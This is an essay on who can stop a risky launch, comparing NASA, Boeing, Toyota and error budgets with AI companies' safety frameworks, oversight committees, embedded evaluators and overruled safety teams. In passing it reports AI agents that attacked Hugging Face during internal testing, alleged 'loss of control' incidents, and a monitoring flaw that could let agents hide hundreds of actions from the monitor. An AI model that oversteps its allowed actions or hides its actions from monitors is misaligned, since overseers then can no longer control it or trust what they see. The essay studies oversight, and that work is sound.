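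Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, went ahead with the launch. The two men crossed out the words of agreement on the flight certificate and wrote by hand that they were still no-go because NASA might lose the shuttle (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). They added that they would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station until a second shuttle fetched them. Griffin thought the risk rating was too pessimistic, and he wanted to finish building the station before the shuttle retired in 2010.

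The reform changed who heard objections. In 1986 they stopped with middle managers, but in 2006 a written objection from two senior officials reached the head of the agency, who had to accept the risk himself and defend his choice in public. Griffin argued in NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013) that a decision of this size deserved top management's attention and that the process had therefore "worked well".

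The objectors still had no veto, only a right to a hearing at the top, and that hearing came late. According to SpaceNews, Griffin had announced in April that NASA would fly with the ramps unchanged, so by June the one person who could rule in the objectors' favour had been publicly committed for two months. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule that a single no-go holds a rocket may describe the final countdown, but officials settled this dispute earlier, at a review where two no-gos did not hold the launch. According to a NASA briefing after what seems to have been a later review, the same two offices had again voted no-go and again did not object to flying. Officials who often vote no-go without objecting to the flight risk ending up like George Ball, whose dissent was heard but not acted on.

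The two votes had no clear effect on the flight. NASA had arranged a similar rescue plan for the previous flight and was already looking for a better ramp. Discovery's safe return is weak evidence about who was right. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle, a single flight would nearly always succeed, but the chance of losing a shuttle over 16 flights would be about 15 per cent. A manager could therefore reasonably accept one such flight even if the engineers were right to condemn the design.

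### Boeing's delegated checkers

An American manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell an airliner. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these authorised representatives could refuse to certify that a design met the rules. Their right came from the regulator, so a Boeing manager could not withdraw it as easily as a chief executive can take back a veto lent to a safety team. But Boeing paid them and, like a bank's risk officers, they checked the work of colleagues who were eager to finish it.

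Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 of employees who represented the FAA in certifying aircraft. Of those who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People differ over what counts as undue pressure, and those who felt it may have been more likely to respond. Still, Boeing collected the answers itself, two years before the first crash. The committee also found that some of these representatives had known of problems with the aircraft and had not told the FAA.

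Delay would have been expensive for Boeing because it was competing with a new Airbus model. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required Southwest's pilots to train in a simulator, so anyone at Boeing who pressed for more pilot training was pressing for something that could have cost the company a lot of money.

Putting the checkers on the government's payroll would have solved only part of the problem. The House committee described disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled the FAA's own specialists, including one over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over who serves as a representative and set penalties for managers who interfere with them, but it kept the system of delegation.

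### The andon cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault can pull the andon cord, which lights up a signal board. A team leader comes over to help fix the fault while the car keeps moving. The line stops only if they haven't finished when the car reaches the end of the work station, so most pulls cost Toyota almost nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish a worker for pulling the cord. They also argue that a power to stop work is unproven until somebody has used or tested it, and Toyota's workers use theirs all the time. Managers have little reason to resist, since a fault is cheaper to repair before other parts cover it.

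Admirers of the andon cord often want to give safety staff something similar. Suppose a short stop costs Toyota $2,000 and a missed fault costs $20,000 to repair later. Pulling the cord is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 10. If delaying an AI model by three weeks costs $100 million and releasing a faulty one would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold is the same. On expected cost alone, a rare delay to an AI release is therefore as easy to justify as one of Toyota's frequent stops.

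A safety lead deciding whether to hold back a release is in a much worse position than the worker. A worker who is wrong nine times out of ten still breaks even for the company, and a month of pulls is enough to show this. A safety lead might hold back four releases in her career. At the same odds, there is a 66 per cent chance that all four were sound, and each mistake would have cost $100 million. If one was faulty, she may never be able to prove it. She therefore needs far more protection than the worker to act on the same evidence.

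NASA had a rough equivalent of the cord, a right to call a safety "time out". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency sometimes disregarded these calls, and warned that such methods work only if employees do not fear retribution and managers pay attention.

### Error budgets

New releases are a common cause of failures in online services. Developers want to release, while the engineers who keep the service running often want them to wait. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google's reliability engineers, describes a way to settle this disagreement. The two sides agree on a reliability target, and the amount of failure it allows becomes an error budget, which the developers may use up on risky releases.

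Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9 per cent allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Suppose a release on day 3 takes the service down for 15 minutes and another on day 10 takes it down for 20. The developers have 8.2 minutes left. They may still release on day 15, but they now have a reason to test for longer, or to try the new version on a few users first. They go ahead, the service fails for 12 minutes, and the total rises to 47, so releases freeze. If the budget always covers the last 30 days, the first failure drops out of the count on day 33, the total falls to 32 and releases resume.

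The argument over the target had taken place months earlier, so no reliability engineer had to persuade anyone that the next release was dangerous or accuse a colleague of carelessness. Power therefore belongs to whoever sets the target. A target of 99.99 per cent would have allowed only 4.3 minutes of downtime, and the freeze would have begun on day 3. If product managers can set the target alone, the reliability engineers merely enforce the managers' plan.

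Somebody also has to grant exceptions to a freeze. Google's published example policy lets urgent repairs and security fixes through, and sends disputes about the calculation or the freeze to the chief technology officer. The officer can override the freeze, but has to set aside a number that both sides accepted before they knew whom it would hurt. The example describes how a freeze should work, so it doesn't establish how often teams obey one.

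An error budget counts failures that have already happened, which is acceptable when users lose a few minutes. A space agency can't wait for crews to die before it stops launching, but it can count near misses, much as an AI company can count unauthorised actions in tests as part of its release criteria. NASA came close to doing this when it compared O-ring erosion with a predicted maximum. Erosion beyond that maximum led to a launch constraint, but the manager who wanted to fly could also waive it.

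### Cost, triggers and protection

People honoured refusals most readily when they had little to lose by stopping, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model of loaned authority would predict. Pulling the andon cord delays a few cars and a release freeze delays some new features, while NASA faced months without a flight and Boeing risked losing orders to Airbus. But where less was at stake in stopping, the rules were also better and objectors were safer, so four cases cannot establish how much of the difference was due to the smaller losses.

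A clear trigger seems to matter more as stopping becomes more expensive. Toyota can leave the decision to the worker's judgement, without a precise trigger, because a mistaken pull of the cord does little harm. At Thiokol, where a delay might have lasted until April, the engineers had no agreed temperature limit, so they had to prove their case in one evening. Boeing's representatives had detailed regulations to apply, but they still had to judge how dangerous a new piece of software was, and pressure could influence that judgement.

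Google's engineers need less protection than most objectors because they only have to report a measurement. McDonald had too little protection, and Thiokol reassigned him after he testified about the launch, restoring him only after members of Congress protested. NASA treated its dissenters much better in 2006. Scolese and O'Connor could object in writing without damaging their careers, and Scolese served as the agency's acting administrator in 2009. But Discovery still flew in July 2006 with the ramps they had wanted NASA to redesign first.

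## The authority AI companies have put in writing

AI companies' published safety policies partly explain who can refuse a launch and who can overrule the refusal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists conditions for halting development and mechanisms of oversight among the features these policies share. But a promise to halt means little unless it is clear who in the company can invoke it and whether that person's superior can overrule them.

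### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI answers most of these questions in an appendix to its 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Question | OpenAI's written answer |
|---|---|
| Who assesses a model? | Staff compile the test results, and the Safety Advisory Group judges them |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
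| Who can override? | The chief executive can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the board can reverse the chief executive |
| Who can remove the assessors? | Leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time and chooses its chair |
| Does OpenAI publish overrides? | It promises to publish its reasons for a deployment decision, but not the group's recommendation |

The Safety Advisory Group can settle a few questions by itself. It decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and whether a model that may be near the most dangerous threshold needs deeper tests. It can't delay a release by withholding its opinion, because leadership may decide without it. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI also expects the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe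 risks. That instruction could be sensible or worrying, depending on whether the group tends to ask for too much or too little.

The one-year terms matter as much as the right to reject advice. A chief executive who finds a member tiresome can let her term run out instead of dismissing her and explaining why. OpenAI says it set one-year terms to get fresh perspectives as well as continuity, and both motives could be behind the same decision not to reappoint someone.

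Leadership can also reorganise the people who do the testing. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether its models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and moved the work into other groups. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that this was part of a restructuring before the company sold shares to the public. The tests may have continued just as well under other managers. But three months earlier, in its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had named the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its rules.

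OpenAI documents the group's reasoning internally, even when the group is overridden. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. An employee who sees a launch go ahead against the group's advice can then file a complaint.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Under OpenAI's framework, staff put test scores into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group uses the scores and other evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the group finds that a model has reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI has committed to halt development while it specifies safeguards. Staff then write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each and the remaining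 risk. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive then decides whether to go ahead and accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review that decision.

Outsiders can see the designation and the release. To conclude that the group had real authority over Astra, they would also need to know what the group recommended between the two and whether the chief executive agreed, but under the framework only employees have a way to ask.

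Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. It could therefore loosen a limit that safety staff negotiated because of what another company did, with no new evidence about its own model.

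### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 for a 90-day review of its safety practices. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports that it became a permanent board committee that September, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee the same year.

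The committee's powers gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits for shareholders but has a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments before they allowed the change. Under the Delaware terms, the committee may require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release (Delaware News, 2025).

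Most importantly, Kolter's committee can block a model's release without first showing that the model has crossed a safety threshold. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

The chief executive would also have trouble taking this right back. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and under the Delaware terms only the nonprofit may appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before making major governance changes. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. Of the decision rights OpenAI has described, this one comes closest to the separate ownership that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy thought formal delegation required.

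However, when OpenAI made the agreements, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, so the directors who would have to back him against the company were also running it. The committee oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, but the Delaware terms explicitly cover only halting releases, not stopping a training run.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter said the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Even a committee with a strong veto could have never done either, since product managers may have fixed problems beforehand to avoid a veto, but confidentiality hides any such fixes too.

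Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy nonprofit and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. He thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could have little to do with what happened. Staff would make a considerable difference because the committee had only four members, one of whom also ran a university department, to oversee a company that releases models every few weeks.

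Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who negotiated one of the agreements, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, he alleged that the company had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court may reject these claims. The best-known of the incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, began in internal testing, so a veto over releases would not have stopped it.

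### Rules for training and internal use

After the attack, OpenAI wrote several new rules for these earlier stages. Its policy statement of 18 November 2026 requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee may oversee them. Under this wording, a model could advance without either body examining it.

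The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September could change more. It would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue a training run, but only if somebody can reject a poor safety case. At Thiokol, the burden fell on those who wanted to stop the launch. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misbehaviour by models, and the company said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

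An OpenAI rule from August 2026, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, is much more specific. Automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text. When something looks suspicious, automated investigators examine what the model did and its recorded reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. An alert suggesting that a model has violated a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

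The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to every use that involves tools. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the covered activity requires, a substantial amount for a company that is short of computers.

Like the error budget, this rule makes stopping the default. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, because the activity stops unless someone shows that the alert is false. The activity should stop within about an hour of the first concern.

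The rule's weak point is the judgement that an alert is false. Suppose the monitor issues 200 alerts in a month and four of them are real. A team that dismisses all 200 will be right 98 per cent of the time, and its members will feel that experience supports them. The research staff who take part in the decision may also lose a day's work if they pause. To find out whether the rule constrains the teams, we would want to know how many alerts they cleared in the 29th minute, and how many of those a second reviewer would have cleared.

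### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making sure the company follows it. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, the chief executive and this officer together made the final decision on whether a model met the required standard. On paper, that gives the officer more authority than the Safety Advisory Group, which has the right to recommend. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Choosing directors can change a company over several years, but it is a slow way to stop a particular launch.

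Until February 2026, the policy also contained a pledge to pause development if Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that pledge and relies instead on risk reports and roadmaps for future safety work. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

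The argument for the change is about competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also says that a leading company can improve the others by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such conversations. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

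The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company that races to set an example also encourages others to race. He pointed out that, as Amodei admits, a company could set the same example from second place. If so, fear of falling behind is a weaker reason to keep training than it first appears. He accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but said that at other times it doesn't.

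A pledge to pause only when ahead of competitors also stops applying when the race is closest, which is probably when safety staff are under the most pressure. Suppose three companies are within two months of each other, and each would pause only if it were six months ahead. None of them would pause, however dangerous their models became, even if all three would prefer that everyone paused.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model predicts this sort of withdrawal once stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic withdrew its pledge openly, so it lost some trust, but outsiders knew what to expect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still delayed some training later that year, although the newsletter Transformer had titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

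### Embedded evaluators

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house teams still do most of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Outsiders have usually tested models through a remote connection shortly before release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this tells outsiders little about how a company monitors the models its own staff use. An evaluator who works inside the company can examine that monitoring directly.

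In March 2026, a staff member at METR, a safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

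These visits changed something even though the visitors had no power to stop a model. It probably helped that a flaw in a monitor is easy to demonstrate and that fixing it doesn't delay a product.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators permanent employee-level access. Altman promised that OpenAI would also provide "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Access, the right to publish and the power to stop the company are separate, and OpenAI gave these organisations much more access than power to stop it.

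OpenAI has given outside groups real but narrow access. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a larger study. Transluce has about six weeks to assess the tests OpenAI uses after training. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought this looked like contract work.

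Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo had published these terms itself. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they have a substantial conversation.

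The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, and it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce, however, can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which are the models outsiders know least about.

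None of the four can stop a company from acting, but they can warn it and, within these limits, the public. An embarrassing report might delay a launch, as a safety team's advice sometimes does, but the chief executive would still make the decision.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although Amodei had given that as a main reason for having embedded evaluators. An assessor with that job could count how many of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations the chief executive rejected in a year. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 comes closest to such a check, because Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions.

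OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that nobody forced it to invite these organisations, and that a first attempt is bound to be limited. Evaluators working on site see valuable secrets and take up researchers' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest managing both problems through measures such as vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival. They also want evaluators to see whatever an employee doing similar work would see, unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI's November terms instead list what each assessor may have.

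### What governments require

The law mostly requires companies to describe their internal governance and let others check it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. Illinois requires an independent audit each year of whether large developers comply with the state's frontier AI law. None of these rules gives a company's safety team the right to refuse a release.

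OpenAI's response shows that such rules may do little to change who makes decisions. Its Frontier Governance Framework makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI must publish material changes to the framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. But to explain who decides on deployment, OpenAI refers readers back to the appendix that gives the chief executive the final decision.

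The effect of these laws depends largely on how officials enforce them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California applies its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The White House accord of September 2026 addresses more of how companies are organised, but it is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies' commitments on outside assessment varied considerably that autumn.

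| Company | Commitments and statements on outside assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uses outside evaluators "when available and feasible"; four agreements with embedded assessors; signed the accord |
| Anthropic | Uses outside evaluators "as appropriate"; promised permanent access at employee level; signed the accord |
| Google DeepMind | Uses outside evaluations "as appropriate"; its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the direction right but the details unsettled; Google signed the accord |
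| Meta | Signed the accord |
| Microsoft | Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, signalled general support for embedded assessments |
| xAI | Elon Musk signalled general support for embedded assessments; signed the accord |

### Proposals and objections

Several proposals would give internal objections more force. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends an internal-deployment team and board. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or to a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, and the most serious would eventually go to a government. The company would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. Executives could still reject a recommendation, but others would be able to see that they had.

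Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for every consequential decision to be recorded in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it, and say whether anyone could still stop or undo it. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary naming anyone who overrode a warning, but the supervisor would keep the challengers' names private so that junior staff could object safely.

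They also propose a test for any claim that somebody can stop a model. A good answer gives a named person, a date, a number someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. Failing that, they would accept a plain admission that nobody has stopped anything yet.

OpenAI's board committee does only moderately well on this test. Its power is dated October 2025 and it has a named chair, Kolter, but four people make the decision, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want one person to make it. Because Kolter has stayed silent, the committee has no number or demonstrated stop to show. It could publish a yearly count of the releases it had delayed or changed without naming any products. The 30-minute rule has a date and a number, but it names teams instead of a person.

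Their last proposal is for companies to publish how long they take to build a model and how long to check one. Suppose a company builds a new model every 8 weeks and its safety team needs 12 weeks to check each. After 48 weeks, the company has built six models and the team has had time to fully check only four. Either two models are waiting, or somebody has shortened the checks. A veto holder in this position will probably come under pressure well before anyone openly overrules her.

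One objection is that a company's supervisors gradually come to see things its way. A supervisor who spends years in the building, depends on the company for access and may hope to work there later could be co-opted, like the critics Selznick described. Money can add to the danger. Thezvi, citing The Information, says OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Rotating the evaluators would help, but new ones would need months to learn how the company works.

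Delay is a more direct drawback. Help Net Security reports that tighter security requirements had already caused OpenAI significant costs and delays to its research. Some of the delayed work may be safety research, and OpenAI gave that research priority when it moved projects into secure systems. A veto can therefore delay the discovery of a fault as well as the release of a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues avoid part of this objection by asking companies only to publish at first, and leaving for later the contracts and laws that would let an outsider stop a model.

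Deciding who should answer for a wrong veto is harder. Suppose a reviewer loses 100 if she approves a model that does serious damage, and nothing if she blocks a safe one. Her best choice is to refuse every model that carries any risk of such damage. If she also loses 5 for blocking a safe model, she should refuse only when the chance of damage is above about 5 per cent. A reviewer who answers for nothing when she refuses will be too strict, and the chief executive will soon have a good reason to take her veto away. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this danger, and compare it to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by its outcome. That would protect a reviewer who approved a model for good reasons. A company would have to review her refusals in the same way to be fair to the product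 team, though it can rarely find out whether a model it never released would have done harm.

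## AI company decisions in which safety staff were bypassed or overruled

A safety team's power to hold back a model can fail in four ways. A company can bypass the team by acting without asking it. It can override the team by going ahead after the team refuses. It can starve the team of the people or computers it needs to do its job. Or it can remove the power by abolishing it, dissolving the team or dismissing the people who use it.

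The best-documented cases come mostly from OpenAI, where former executives testified under oath in a lawsuit and some safety staff publicly explained why they left. Other companies may have behaved better, or may have leaked less. Fortune (2025) described a large collection of complaints about OpenAI that two nonprofit watchdogs compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. Such records probably overstate how often safety staff lose, because staff who win a dispute rarely take it to a journalist. For example, if safety staff won 30 disputes and lost 10, but half of the losses and only one of the wins leaked, outsiders would hear of five losses and one win and conclude that safety staff nearly always lose.

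### The test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review and had used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. According to the summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. In the winter of 2022, Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

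Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* recounts that Microsoft was publicly testing its chatbot, then known as Sydney, in November 2022, and that its faults were already evident. This was probably the test that Hagey described. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months before February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

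Microsoft's account and Hagey's can both be true, since the safety board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the general release. If so, the review came too late for the first members of the public who used the model. Postponing a trial in one country would presumably have done Microsoft little commercial harm, so this is a poor example of a decision right failing under heavy commercial pressure. It may have failed for a more ordinary reason, such as the product team not thinking that a trial counted as a release.

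A bypass is hard to detect because it produces no refusal. Nobody had to overrule the safety board, and OpenAI's directors could not object to a test they had not heard about. A veto therefore also needs a rule requiring people to submit their plans, and someone to check whether they have.

Microsoft received one warning before it launched Bing Chat in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI told Microsoft the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft launched it anyway. OpenAI had built the model but seems to have had only a right to be heard over how Microsoft used it, so Microsoft rejected OpenAI's advice rather than bypassing it. After the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, a precaution it could have taken beforehand.

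### An exemption the lawyers may not have given

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another possible bypass under oath in 2026. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

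Murati now runs a rival AI company, and she testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another competitor, had brought against OpenAI. But she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and helped bring him back, so she has not always opposed him. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's change into a profit-making business, so the verdict did not settle whether Murati was right about this conversation. Her testimony is also about what Altman told her, so it does not establish whether the model skipped the review.

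If she is right, the weak point was the exemption. A safety board that can veto any model it reviews may still have no say in which models it reviews. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings had a similar gap, because the manager who wanted to fly could waive it. A company could easily close the gap by making an exemption valid only when the lawyers send it to the safety board in writing.

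### The directors who dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, a much stronger right than any safety committee had. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Hagey's account, besides the Indian test and the two missing approvals, the directors had been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

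Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the board had voiced "extreme concern" when the company released ChatGPT without telling its members first. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness.

The directors were therefore acting on a loss of trust, in which safety reviews played a part, rather than blocking a particular model on the advice of safety staff. Sutskever, the chief scientist, was the director closest to being a safety representative. He voted to dismiss Altman and told him the news.

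More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned after five days with a reconstituted board, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. Sutskever signed a petition for Altman's return, then left the board along with several others who had voted for the dismissal.

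Nobody had the formal authority to override the directors, but the staff and Microsoft could make their decision worthless. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held rights to use its technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him (Antena 3's Romanian report, *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*).

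The episode fits Romer and Rosenthal's point that the value of a refusal depends on what follows it. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI under Altman at 4, OpenAI under somebody they trusted at 7, and an empty OpenAI whose staff had moved to Microsoft at 1. When they voted, they thought they were choosing 7 over 4. Once the staff had signed the letter, the choice was between 1 and 4. At Microsoft, the same people could have kept building the same kind of models, and OpenAI's directors would have had no say over their work.

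Murati defended her part in reversing the dismissal, testifying that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She had also feared that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI. Toner, however, said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would decide it. On that view, the directors might have held out if one senior executive had backed them.

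Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued that authority inside a company is always on loan, and that only separate ownership makes it secure. The directors' right was as close to owned as a company's rules could make it, but it still failed because the company's value depended on employees who could leave. This failure also counts against the simplest form of the binding view, which says that the holder of a right need not persuade anyone. The directors had to persuade several hundred employees and failed. Some may have thought the dismissal was wrong, and others may have feared for their jobs, but either motive was enough to defeat it.

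Mass departure could in principle protect a safety team as it protected Altman, but few safety teams are large enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members shortly before the company broke it up, equivalent to about 3 per cent of the company's staff in November 2023.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" (compute means the specialised chips used to train and run models).

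*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who said the team never got anything close to that share. The team received an ordinary budget, which the company reassessed each quarter, and executives routinely rejected the requests it made for extra chips between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions.

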